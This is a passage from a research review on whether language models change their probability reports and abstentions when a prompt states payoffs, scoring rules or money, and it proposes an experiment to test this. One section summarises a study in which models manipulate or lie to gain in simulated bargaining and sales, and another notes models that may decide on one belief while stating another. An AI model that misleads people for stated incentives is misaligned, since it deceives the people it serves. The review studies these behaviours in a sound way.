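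The main measure was how much less likely the model became to answer when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. Moon averaged this drop over the stated probabilities where the rule requires a switch from answering to abstaining (60% to 85%), then subtracted the average for the other stated probabilities. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that switched at the right points but only gradually could score 0.22, still well above the checkpoints' average.

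The final version of OLMo 3 scored highest, at 0.093. With a threshold of 50%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated probability was 55%. With a threshold of 90%, this switching point rose only to 68%. In the Tulu 3 checkpoints, the switching point fell as the threshold rose.

Part of the problem may be that a model doesn't fully rely on the probability it is given. Moon estimated how much each model relied on that probability and how much on its own judgement of the answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave the two about equal weight, so the test can't show whether they applied the wrong threshold or used a different probability from the one supplied. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability and still hardly used the threshold, which suggests that it had trouble applying the rule.

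When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints rose from about 0.04 to between 0.30 and 0.51. This matches what Wu and colleagues found with their gamble. The larger GPT-5.5 did far better when Sun and colleagues gave it a probability and a table of costs, at least when it could reason first. However, those costs applied to labelling a row of data, where GPT-5.5 had no answer of its own to withhold.

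### Why some models respond and others don't

The effect of a higher threshold on abstention ranges from none to a clear rise in these studies. Model size explains some of this variation. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at 90% than at 75%, while none of the four final checkpoints that Moon ran on a similar set of 200 questions did so detectably. In three of Moon's model families, the larger model also responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But a model that responds to the threshold when given a probability may not do so when it has to judge its own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 in the supplied-probability test, though over only 20 questions. Their abstention on ordinary questions rose by just 3 percentage points when the threshold went from 50% to 90% (see table).

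Size can't explain why the 11 frontier models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested abstained about as often whatever the penalty. The prompts in that study stated only a penalty, while the prompts that changed the largest models' choices stated the confidence threshold for answering. A model given a penalty of 9 has to work out that it should answer only if it is at least 90% confident, and it may skip this calculation. The payoff for abstaining may matter too. Moon cites *I-CALM* (2026), in which models' choices to answer depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Abstaining always earned 0 in the studies by Mohamadi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. No study here varies both the form of the rule and the size of the model, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

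The best-supported conclusion is that strong models can shift their choices in the direction the rule rewards, but by much less than it requires. The strongest models in these studies date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### How abstaining differs from writing a number

Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, a model can get the best expected score by reporting its belief, even if it ignores the rule. When a model chooses between answering and abstaining, no fixed habit is best at every threshold, so it has to use the stated points. A model that fails to do this may still report its beliefs honestly under a proper rule, but the failure makes it less likely that those reports came from maximising the payment.

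Abstaining also conflicts with the habit of answering that Kalai and colleagues trace to training and grading, while writing 70% instead of 95% does not. Models might therefore respond more readily to payoffs on a number than to points for abstaining. The selection prize in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues raised reported probabilities, which fits this explanation, although a prize for a high number also favours sounding confident.

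A model's choice to answer or abstain gives less information about its belief than a written probability does. If a stated rule moved that belief from 95% to 85%, the model would make the same decisions at every threshold up to 85%, but its written probability would change. A flat abstention rate therefore doesn't rule out that a stated payoff shifts the model's underlying probabilities.

The linear rule requires less of a model than these tests. The best report depends only on whether the model's belief is above or below 50%, which is also the threshold for answering when the penalty is 1 point, and the model never has to abstain. A model that answers every question even at a penalty of 100 points might still report 100% under the linear rule, though it would have to notice that exaggerating raises its expected score.

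## Does the promise of money, or its amount, change anything?

In the experiments so far, the stated payoff determined which answer earned the most. A promise of money can also leave the best answer unchanged. The correct answer to an arithmetic question is the best one to give whether the prompt offers nothing, $0.50 or $50 for it. Likewise, a larger payment under the same scoring rule doesn't change a risk-neutral forecaster's best report.

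People often respond to such offers anyway, because money can make them try harder. A language model might similarly reason for longer, or it might give the same answer with higher stated confidence. Most studies of money offers measured accuracy or effort, which would not reveal a change in stated confidence alone. Only one of the studies below recorded the probabilities that models reported.

### Money for correct answers

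Economists run experiments with "real-effort tasks", small chores such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between February 2025 and March 2026. Each model tried each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt mentioned neither money nor people. Of the other four, two promised $0.50 for each correct answer and two said that there was no payment. One prompt in each pair also told the model that it was a human participant.

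| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 68.5% |
| No payment | 68.1% |
| $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Human participant, no payment | 68.6% |
| Human participant, $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

With 3,680 answers per prompt, an average gain of two or three points would probably have shown up. For individual models on individual tasks, the differences were mostly within ten points, or two answers out of 20, and followed no pattern. Some p-values in the regression table are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages support the conclusion without the table.

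Adding a human role makes sense, since a model playing a person might act as if it wanted the money. Accuracy in that role didn't change with the offer either.

The study provides little evidence about whether offering money changes effort. Under the neutral prompt, the models got at least 90% right on four of the eight tasks, so extra effort could not have helped much there. Reasoning and answer together were limited to 2,048 tokens, and a longer reply counted as wrong, so a model that reasoned longer because of the money could have lost marks. Belotti and colleagues argue that a language model has no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computational process. This is doubtful for reasoning models, which can write more reasoning for one prompt than for another. Comparing token counts with and without the offer would test the claim, but they report them only for the neutral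 prompt. They also didn't ask the models for probabilities.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 3*, had earlier tested tips and threats on models from 2024 and early 2025, using 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. The promised tips ranged from $1,000 to $1 trillion and had no effect on performance, according to Ukranews' *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats*. Accuracy on some individual questions changed by up to 36%, according to Search Engine Journal, but Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help on which question. With about 300 questions and several prompts, some large changes will happen by chance.

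### Larger stakes

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, varied the amount of money in a decision task. The model divided 100 points between two assets. The prompt stated that one of them, chosen at random, would pay out, and gave the number of dollars each point would return in each asset. After 25 rounds with different returns, they scored the consistency of the choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means that someone maximising a single utility function could have made all 25 choices.

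In their standard prompt, Wang, Yao and colleagues told the model that one of its decisions would determine its payoff and asked it to maximise that payoff. In another version, they removed the payment and asked for the solutions the model liked most. This lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.004 from a perfect 1.000 (p = 0.023), which they reasonably treat as too small to matter.

They then multiplied the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000. Of the four models, they point out a decline only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows its scores in the investment task and in a second task, where it divided the points between itself and another player.

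| Stakes | Investing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| ×10 | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| ×100 | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| ×1,000 | 0.802 | 0.935 |

Multiplying both returns by the same number doesn't change the best split for a risk-neutral investor, or for one with constant relative risk aversion, so a falling score seems to reflect more mistakes. In comparable investment experiments, people averaged between 0.881 and 0.980, so at the highest stakes Qwen did worse than people usually do.

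Qwen's behavior under higher stakes is unlikely to reflect nervousness about losing money. Wang, Yao and colleagues raised the stakes by multiplying the returns in each question by up to a thousand, but left the worked example in the prompt at 0.8 and 0.2 dollars per point. The larger numbers may have confused a small model regardless of what they stood for, and this design can't separate that explanation from a response to the stakes.

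The score also can't show whether the payoff affects a model's choices. A model that put 50 points into each asset every round, ignoring the returns, would score a perfect 1, because an investor with logarithmic utility and no other money would choose the same split. GPT-4o's score of 1.000 could therefore come from careful maximising or from a habit of splitting the points evenly.

Researchers have no settled practice on whether to mention payment. Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed 12 published economic experiments on language models and found that four described a hypothetical payment to the model, six didn't, and two did in only some tasks.

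### Rewards, threats and effort

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested ten motivational sentences on five models, mostly from 2024. They put a sentence in front of each of 1,305 tasks, which ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion. One sentence promised a $1,000 reward, and another threatened a loss of money. Others used encouragement or guilt, or said the task was futile.

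When researchers asked the models to rate their motivation on a numerical scale, the promises and threats raised the ratings and the discouraging sentences lowered them. This is weak evidence that anything changed beyond what the models said, because the models learned from text written by people, and a person who had just heard about a $1,000 reward would also be expected to say she was keen.

The models' behaviour is more informative. When they had to pick one of two tasks, they picked a task more often if it came with the $1,000 reward. Here the money does change the best response, because it makes one option worth more than the other.

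When the models had only one task and the reward couldn't affect which option was better, some models scored higher for effort or quality on some prompts and others didn't. Another language model gave the scores, on a scale from 1 to 7. The threat of losing money lengthened every model's answers, and it raised effort and quality more than the promised reward did in all models except Llama 3.1 8B. Calling the task meaningless made answers shorter and worse. A longer answer doesn't necessarily contain more thought, though, so length is a crude measure of effort.

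Nahum and colleagues didn't ask the models how likely they were to be right. Their discouraging prompts would be awkward to use for that question, because one told the model that the task was probably too difficult for it. Unlike a promised reward, this is information about the chance of success, so an honest forecaster would lower her confidence after hearing it.

### Betting with an invented currency

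In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) predicted whether each answer was right. In half of the runs, the predictors only said yes or no. In the other half, they started with a million units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. After each round of 25 questions, the predictors learned the results and, if they were betting, their new balance.

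The predictions were right 79.1% of the time without bets and 81.5% with them (p = 0.089, from nine runs of each kind). Even if this gain is real, the coins may not explain it, because the betting prompt also told the model that it was an expert gambler, while the plain prompt called it a careful forecaster. The models that bet did worse in the first round (75.3% against 79.4%) but were ahead by four or five percentage points in each later round, so the advantage appeared only after feedback.

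The feedback contained an easy pattern. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly and the other two did badly, so always predicting success for the four and failure for the two would have been right 86% of the time. The models that bet reached 87% in the last round. Seeing their balance change may have helped them learn this pattern faster, which is a different effect from the coins acting as an incentive.

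Todasco puts more weight on the sizes of the bets, which rose with accuracy.

| Stake (LLMCoin) | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of the trend in the table arises because large bets were more common late in the game, when predictions were better overall. Balances grew from 1 million to an average of 6.7 million coins over the four rounds, while accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. The largest bets probably do reflect the model's confidence, since the top 170 were still more accurate than the last round's average by more than ten points.

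The models didn't bet in the way that would maximise their expected coins. At even odds, a risk-neutral bettor gains on average from any prediction more than 50% likely to be right, so she should stake all the coins she is allowed to, putting as much as possible on the predictions she is surest of. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every question in the first round, although 70% of its predictions were right. With the accuracies Todasco reports, bettors who divided their whole balance equally among the 150 predictions each round would have finished with about 7.0 million coins on average, slightly more than the models' 6.7 million. The models' varied stakes carried some information about their confidence, but they probably left many coins unstaked.

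Stakes also rank predictions only roughly by probability, because a risk-neutral bettor stakes the maximum on her surest predictions whether she thinks they are 80% or 99% likely to be right. Todasco suggests replacing the bets with probabilities scored by the quadratic or logarithmic rule, but the pilot didn't do this.

### Restated goals and binding incentives

A promise of points can give a model a new reason to act differently, or it can just repeat a goal the model already has. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared these two cases in six simulated situations where a model could gain by misleading someone. The study tested six models at three incentive levels, from none to high.

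In the sales situation, the model answered a buyer's questions about a product, and the prompt said either that its performance wasn't tracked or that each sale earned 10 or 100 points. A seller already has a reason to sell, so the 10-point reward restates the goal and the 100-point reward multiplies the stake by ten. In the bargaining situation, two models divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them. The incentive was an expected penalty of 0, 80 or 250 tokens for misstating that value. At 250, exaggerating always loses more than it can gain, so the best response changes.

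The table shows how much the rate of manipulation changed with the incentive in each situation, averaged over the models regardless of direction.

| Situation | Stated incentive | Change in manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over tokens | Penalty for a false valuation | 0.250 |
| Committee choosing a candidate | Points if the model's favourite wins | 0.181 |
| Sorting a user's inbox | Rating for keeping the user on core work | 0.079 |
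| Contributing to a shared fund | Bonus for tokens kept | 0.054 |
| Debating before jurors | Points for persuading the jurors | 0.014 |
| Selling a product | 10 or 100 points per sale | 0.010 |

The split between the first two incentives, which Zaman and colleagues call binding, and the other four, which they call inert, is less clean than those labels suggest. In their list of prompts, only the bargaining incentive enters the payoffs, while the committee incentive is a sentence about performance, like the other four. They also warn that the sizes aren't directly comparable between situations. The inbox average combines changes of about 0.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 with changes of less than 0.05 for the other four models.

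So the case rests mainly on bargaining, where it is good. At the highest penalty, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that didn't reason first, hardly changed. This fits the evidence from labelling decisions and abstention that models often fail to apply a stated payoff when they answer without reasoning. (Which versions took part is slightly unclear. The paper names GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its list of identifiers gives GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.)

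The bargaining penalty was stated in a prompt, and no model kept any tokens, which counts against Zaman and colleagues' conclusion that stating an incentive in a prompt isn't enough to make a model act on it. A stated incentive seems to work when it changes which answer earns most, at least for models that reason about it. For scoring rules, this suggests that replacing the quadratic rule with the linear one could change reports, while promising ten times as much under the same rule would probably do little. This is an extrapolation, because the study measured manipulation and didn't ask for probabilities.

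### Tips and stated probabilities

The one study that recorded probabilities is older. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B to forecast 100 events, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of 2024. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations, including a tip, high personal stakes, an emotional appeal and a prompt about a scoring rule. The table shows how far the forecasts were from 50% on average and how much each variation changed the squared error. A positive change means worse forecasts.

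| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.4 | |
| Emotional appeal | 13.4 | +0.004 |
| High personal stakes | 14.2 | +0.004 |
| Scoring rule | 14.8 | +0.006 |
| Tip | 16.0 | +0.006 |
| Paraphrase the question | 16.5 | −0.008 |

The tip moved forecasts 2.6 points further from 50%. With almost 400 forecasts per prompt, this is roughly two and a half standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The forecasts didn't become more accurate, and none of the changes in squared error in the table was statistically significant. The 1.4-point change with the scoring rule could easily be chance.

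The tip may have had this effect without the model responding to money. Of the 37 variations, 34 moved the forecasts further from 50% than the plain request did. Asking the model to paraphrase the question moved them 3.1 points, more than the tip did. Almost any extra instruction seems to have made these models more decisive, so comparing a tip only with the plain request would exaggerate the effect of the money.

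Tone can also raise stated confidence without any offer of payment. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised models' stated confidence, which became less closely related to their token probabilities. Telling the models to match their stated confidence to those probabilities had no significant effect. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes a similar problem with incentives. Praise for caution or for confident brevity can change how often a model hedges and how often it is confidently wrong, even when the questions are equally hard.

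Schoenegger and colleagues tested four models, all from 2024. No later study appears to have offered a current model a tip and recorded the probabilities it stated.

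## How can an experiment tell whether a model is responding to the payment?

A sentence about payment can change a model's reports because the model follows the payment formula, because it reacts to the mention of money, or because almost any added sentence makes it more decisive. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by stating several rules, each of which pays most for a very different report on the same question. The basic test takes a few thousand calls to a model, and anyone with API access could run it.

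### Choosing the questions

The first set of questions has known probabilities. One prompt describes an urn with 100 balls, 70 of them red, and asks the model to report the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a single random draw will be red. Nine such urns, with 10, 20 and so on up to 90 red balls, cover most of the scale.

The wording of the request can affect whether a model responds to the payment. Sun and colleagues ended their prompt for the quadratic rule by asking for the model's "true subjective probability". That wording suits a proper rule, but a model that believes 70% and answers the question as asked would also report 70% under the linear rule, even though it could earn more by exaggerating. Asking for "your report" in every condition, including the neutral one, leaves the model free to follow the payment.

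A weakness of urns is that the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Real forecasting questions, such as whether a particular bill will pass this year, make the model form its own estimate. Nobody knows the true probability of such an event, so the average neutral report serves as the reference for q. The experimenter should split the neutral reports at random, using one half to set the reference and the other half as the neutral condition. If the same reports are used for both, the neutral condition agrees with the reference by construction.

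Under the linear rule, the best report switches from 0% to 100% when the probability passes 50%, so noise in a reference of 48% could reverse the prediction. The simplest solution is to drop questions with a reference between 45% and 55%. The remaining questions should be spread over the scale. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a version of their study of medical questions, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled heart patients evenly from 20 bands of true probability. An experimenter could do the same with bands of neutral reports.

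Each question needs a new conversation every time. Yamin and colleagues point out that asking people for a belief can change what they do next, and earlier answers in the same conversation could likewise influence a model. Running the conditions in random order also helps, because any change the provider makes during the run then affects all of them about equally. Web search should be off, or news that breaks during the run could change the forecasts.

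### Paying for error and paying unevenly

The conditions so far are the neutral one and the quadratic, logarithmic and linear rules. The logarithmic rule needs a minimum payment. If that minimum makes a report of 0% earn the same as a report of 1%, an honest report still has the highest expected payment for all nine urns.

Under the linear rule, a model that sounds surer whenever it reads about scoring resembles a maximiser. Two more rules separate them.

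The *error rule* pays the squared distance between the report and the outcome, which is the amount the quadratic rule subtracts. A report of r earns (1 − r)² if the ball is red and r² if it isn't, so the expected payment is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The average payment is lowest when the model reports its honest probability, q, and rises as the report moves away from q, so the best report is whichever end of the scale is farther from q. With q = 0.7, reporting 0% earns 0.70 on average, reporting 100% earns 0.30 and reporting 70% earns 0.21. A model that pursues the payment should therefore report 0% for an event it considers likely, which no model would do merely to sound confident.

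The *uneven rule* pays 3r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. The expected payment is

3qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − q) + (4q − 1)r,

a straight line in r that rises whenever q is above 0.25. The best report is then 100%, even for an event that is less likely than not. With q = 0.4, an honest report earns 0.84 on average and a report of 100% earns 1.20. A model that went to the nearer end out of habit would report 0% and earn 0.60.

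The table compares a risk-neutral maximiser's reports with those of a model that sounds surer under any rule.

| Belief | Linear rule | Uneven rule | Error rule | Sounds surer under any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | below 20% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% | below 40% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 0% | above 70% |

The most useful measure is the difference between the probabilities a model reports for the same question under two scoring rules. If a model's own estimate is 40% and it maximises its expected payment, it reports 100 percentage points more under the uneven rule than under the linear rule. A model that ignores both rules, or reacts to any scoring in the same way, reports about the same probability under both. Both conditions mention payment, so the effect of merely mentioning it cancels out.

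A model that raises all its reported probabilities when it reads about scoring would move in the right direction under the uneven rule at 40%, but in the wrong direction under the linear rule at 40% and the error rule at 70%. The test can therefore still distinguish it from a model that responds to the payment.

The error rule has the same formula as the usual Brier score, where lower is better, so a model could easily misread it as a penalty. The prompt should state that the model receives this amount in points and that more points are better.

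Risk aversion can again make the predictions hard to tell apart. At a belief of 70%, a maximiser with logarithmic utility and no other money would report 30% under the error rule, the same as a model that simply reversed its answer. Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize avoids this problem. Dividing the uneven payments by three keeps those chances at or below 100%.

### How much the prompt explains

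A prompt can describe the same rule in more or less detail, and each added detail leaves the model with one fewer step to do.

| What the prompt gives | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| The rule's name | Recall the formula, work out the payments, average them using its belief, choose |
| The formula | Work out the payments, average them, choose |
| A table of what each report pays if the event happens and if it doesn't | Average the payments, choose |
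| The expected payment for each report | Choose |

The error and uneven rules start at the second row because only the quadratic, logarithmic and linear rules have familiar names. The last row requires q, which the experimenter knows for an urn. For a forecasting question, the experimenter can use the reference instead.

If a model's reports change between two neighbouring rows, the model probably wasn't doing the step that the prompt took over. For example, a model might report 70% under the linear formula and 100% once the prompt lists the expected payments. That model exaggerates when the prompt shows that doing so raises its expected payment, but it didn't work this out from the formula.

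A list of payments can also influence reports for other reasons. Danz and colleagues found that showing people the numbers behind the quadratic rule pulled their reports towards 50%, and *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms this pull using the same data. To check for it in a model, the experimenter can compare reports under the quadratic formula with reports under the quadratic table. A table that awards one point for every report is also worth including, because it gives a maximiser no reason to prefer any report. A shift in that condition therefore comes from the list of options or the mention of points.

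The experiment should also vary the assurance that honesty scores best, which Sun and colleagues included in their prompt. It needs prompts with both the quadratic rule and the assurance, with the rule alone, and with the assurance alone. If the assurance alone produces the same reports as the assurance with the rule, the rule probably added nothing.

Under the linear rule the assurance is false, so a model that reports 100% anyway has probably checked the formula, while one that reports 70% may have believed the assurance. An experimenter who doesn't want to mislead the model can leave this condition out.

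The full design has about 40 conditions: five rules, each with three or four levels of detail, with or without the assurance. A sensible first experiment would use only the neutral condition and the five formulas. With nine urns and 50 repeats, these six conditions take 2,700 calls.

### Understanding, calculating and pursuing

A model that reports 70% under the linear rule may have misunderstood the rule, failed to work out the best report, or worked it out and not acted on it. Two extra questions, each asked in its own conversation, help distinguish these possibilities.

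To test whether a model understands a rule, the experimenter states the rule and asks what a report of 80% would earn. The linear rule pays 0.80 if the ball is red and 0.20 if it isn't, the error rule pays 0.04 or 0.64, and the uneven rule pays 2.40 or 0.20. A model that gets these payments wrong can't be following the rule, whatever probabilities it reports.

To test whether a model can do the calculation, the experimenter describes a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and asks which report would give her the highest expected payment. The question is about someone else, so the model can answer "100%" without making a false statement itself.

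The reports in the main test then show whether the model responds to the payment. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson classify such tests as indirect because they examine behaviour within the payment scheme. The calculation question is closer to their experiment in which people simply chose among the paired chances the scheme offered.

A model that passes both checks may not have done the calculation in the main test, where it wasn't asked to. The condition that lists the expected payments removes the need to calculate, so if the model still reports 70% even though the list shows that 100% earns the most, a failure to calculate can't be the reason.

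The experimenter can add a condition that tells the model to choose the report with the highest expected payment. This shows whether the model can find that report when instructed to, so the results shouldn't count as evidence that it pursues payments without being told to.

Sun and colleagues separate estimation errors from response errors by splitting a model's total loss into the loss from reporting a wrong probability and the loss from choosing an action that didn't fit the reported probability. The same split works for the linear rule when the model has to estimate q from evidence. Suppose the evidence implies 55%, the model's neutral report is 45%, and its report under the linear rule is 0%. It earns 0.45 on average, but would earn 0.55 by reporting 100%. The whole loss comes from the estimate, because 0% is the best response to a belief of 45%.

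The part of the loss that comes from the response can be negative. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash at high effort made slightly better decisions on the tables with five features than its reported probabilities implied. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model may decide using one belief and state another. In the payment test, a poor neutral report can therefore make a good response look like a mistake.

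### Measuring the shift

Under the linear rule, a natural measure for a belief above one half is

(r − q)/(1 − q).

For a belief q above one half, the measure is (r − q)/(1 − q), where r is the report. It is 0 for an honest report and 1 for a report of 100%. At a belief of 70%, a report of 85% scores 0.5 and a report of 64% scores −0.2. For beliefs below one half, the measure is (q − r)/q. Under the other improper rules, the experimenter divides the move from the belief towards the best report by the distance between the two. For example, the error rule's measure at a belief of 70% is (0.7 − r)/0.7.

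The measure can also be interpreted in terms of money. Under the linear rule, a report of r earns (2q − 1)(r − q) more than an honest report of q. Dividing this by the gain from claiming certainty gives (r − q)/(1 − q), so a score of 0.5 means the report earns half of the possible gain from exaggerating. The same holds for the uneven rule when q is above 0.25.

Dividing by 1 − q magnifies noise at high probabilities. A five-point spread between repeats becomes 0.125 on this scale at 60% and 0.5 at 90%, so a plain average of the scores would depend too much on the urn with 90 red balls. A better summary adds up the shifts over several urns and divides by the total room for exaggeration. For the urns with 60, 70, 80 and 90 red balls, that room is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1, so the summary is the sum of the four shifts.

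An average can hide a few extreme reports. Suppose a model reports 70% in 45 of 50 repeats under the linear rule and 100% in the other five. The average is 73%, the same as if every report had risen by three points, but the model responded fully to the payment in five repeats and not at all in the rest.

The two cases differ in the share of reports at exactly 0% or 100%, which is 10% in one and zero in the other. Finding five such reports out of 50, against none in the neutral condition, narrowly misses significance at the 5% level (p = 0.056 by Fisher's exact test), so the experimenter should pool this share over several urns.

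The average report is most misleading for the urn with 50 red balls. Under the linear rule, every report for that urn has the same expected payment, and a model that reported 0% half the time and 100% the other half would average 50%, just like a model that always reported honestly. A chart of all the reports would show the difference.

### How many repeats

Suppose a model's reports on one question have a standard deviation of 0.05 between repeats, and the experimenter wants to detect a shift of 0.03. The usual formula for comparing two averages gives

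n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05/0.03)² ≈ 44

reports in each condition. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a shift that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, which is the chance of finding a shift of 0.03 if there is one.

A spread of 0.05 is optimistic for hard questions. In the medical tasks that Yamin and colleagues used, the standard deviation between repeats averaged just under 0.10 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.17, depending on the model and the task. The number of reports needed grows with the square of the spread, so detecting a shift of 0.03 takes about 175 reports per condition at a spread of 0.10 and about 500 at 0.17. The spread should be much smaller for urn questions, because the prompt contains the answer.

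Detecting a large shift takes far fewer repeats. If the linear rule moved a model from 70% to 100%, a handful of reports per condition would be enough to show it, even at a spread of 0.10. The experimenter needs hundreds of repeats mainly to detect partial responses or to claim confidently that a model doesn't respond.

Repeating one question 500 times measures the shift on that question precisely but reveals little about other questions. For the forecasting set, 50 questions with ten repeats each are more informative than five questions with 100 each. The question should also be the unit of analysis. Zhou and colleagues resampled whole search queries when they calculated their intervals, because six reports on the same query aren't six independent observations.

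Testing 40 conditions on nine urns gives about 360 comparisons with the neutral condition. If no rule had any effect, roughly 18 of them would still look significant at the 5% level. The experimenter should therefore name a few main comparisons before running the experiment, such as the linear rule against the uneven rule at 30% and 40%, and the linear rule against the error rule at 70%.

### What can go wrong

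A model may round its reports to familiar numbers, so that the chart shows piles at 70%, 75% and 80% with nothing between them. If a model rounds to the nearest five, a real shift from 73% to 77% disappears because both become 75%, while a shift from 72% to 74% looks like a five-point shift from 70% to 75%. Urns with 33 or 67 red balls make rounding visible, since a model that reports 65% when there are 67 red balls has clearly rounded.

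An example in the instructions can also make answers pile up at one number. Sun and colleagues illustrated the answer format with "Probability: 0.37", and Yamin and colleagues used 0.50 for both "No" and "Yes". An unsure model may move its answer towards the example, which would produce a pile at that number in every condition. Experimenters can avoid this by describing the format without an example.

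Some replies won't contain a usable probability. Zhou and colleagues counted these as errors rather than trying to repair them. The error rate was 0.33% in the neutral condition, zero with the selection prize and 0.67% when they added the quadratic score, too low to matter. A larger difference between conditions would itself be a result. Suppose a model reports 70% in 30 of 50 repeats under the linear rule and refuses to answer in the other 20, but never refuses under the quadratic rule. Its reports under the linear rule average an honest 70%, but the difference in refusals shows that the rule affected it.

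A model may also advise against misreporting to raise the payment. It might write that 100% would maximise the payment but that its honest estimate is 70%. This model has understood the rule and calculated the best-paying report, but a program that extracts the first number would record full exaggeration. Such replies should be most common under the linear, uneven and error rules, where honest reports earn less. The experimenter has to decide in advance which number counts and should read a sample of full replies.

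Sun and colleagues prevented such remarks by asking for exactly one line and no extra text. This makes the reports easy to collect, but it leaves a model no room to calculate the expected payments unless it reasons before answering. With reasoning switched off, a model would probably give the same report under every formula unless the prompt listed the expected payments. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would test this. Where the provider returns the number of reasoning tokens, the experimenter can also check whether the model reasons for longer under the uneven rule than in the neutral condition. If it doesn't, it probably never worked out what the rule pays.

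## What can a payoff mean to a system that cannot keep money?

A language model can calculate exactly what a scoring rule pays, but it never receives the payment. It has no account to hold money, and it can't spend points from one conversation in the next. Whether a promised payment gives the model any reason to prefer one report to another depends on how payment affects choices in general. Experimental economists had to answer that question for people before they could trust their own experiments.

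### What payment does in a laboratory

To test a theory of markets, an economist needs to know how much each buyer values the goods, but she can't observe people's tastes. In *Experimental economics* (1976), Vernon Smith described a solution he called induced value, in which the experimenter sets the value of the goods by paying people for acquiring them. For example, she might promise a buyer $5 for his first token, $3 for his second and $2 for his third. If tokens sell at $2.50, he gains $2.50 on the first and 50 cents on the second but would lose 50 cents on the third, so he should buy two. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much he enjoys money, only that he prefers more of it to less.

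In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) states as a precept that people given a costless choice between two options that differ only in the amount of reward always take the larger amount. In *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (2010, first published in 1982), he added that the reward must depend on what the subject does and must outweigh the subject's other motives. The case for proper scoring rules rests on the same conditions, which a payment stated in a prompt meets only in part.

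The first question is whether the model wants more of the reward. Smith traces the value of a laboratory token to the holder's right to exchange it for cash. Without that right, he writes, a subject has no more reason to buy tokens than an investor would have to buy Chrysler shares that gave no claim on the company's earnings. A model has no such right. But Smith also allows for "game value", the satisfaction a person may take in a make-believe profit. If the person values a larger make-believe profit more than a smaller one, game value pushes behaviour in the same direction as cash. A scoring rule can therefore work on a model that cannot keep money, as long as the model treats a higher stated score as better. The evidence that models do this is mixed. Models more often picked tasks that came with a promised $1,000, but promised tips didn't make their answers more accurate.

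The reward depends on the model's report only in the prompt's description. If the prompt asks about an urn, the experimenter may never draw a ball. A student who doubts a promise of payment can ask earlier participants whether they were paid, and can complain if she isn't. The model can only go by the written promise, and nothing happens to it if the promise is false.

Payment is probably least reliable at outweighing other motives. Smith notes that subjects find it tiresome to watch prices, calculate and trade, so experimenters usually add a small commission to each trade (five cents in two of his markets) to make even barely profitable trades worthwhile. If that isn't enough, they can pay more. A user writing a prompt can promise a trillion dollars as easily as one, so the size of the promise doesn't show that she means it. The motive to outweigh is also different in a model, whose training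 may have given it a settled habit of writing its best estimate. Payment and habit favour the same report under a proper rule but conflict under the linear rule, where a report of 70% might show only that the habit outweighed the payment.

Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, treats the adequacy of payoffs as an extra hypothesis in any experimental test. When subjects don't behave as a theory predicts, either the theory is wrong or the payoffs were too weak to test it. An experimenter can raise the payoffs and test people again, but it's unclear what a stronger payoff would be for a model.

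### People who know they won't be paid

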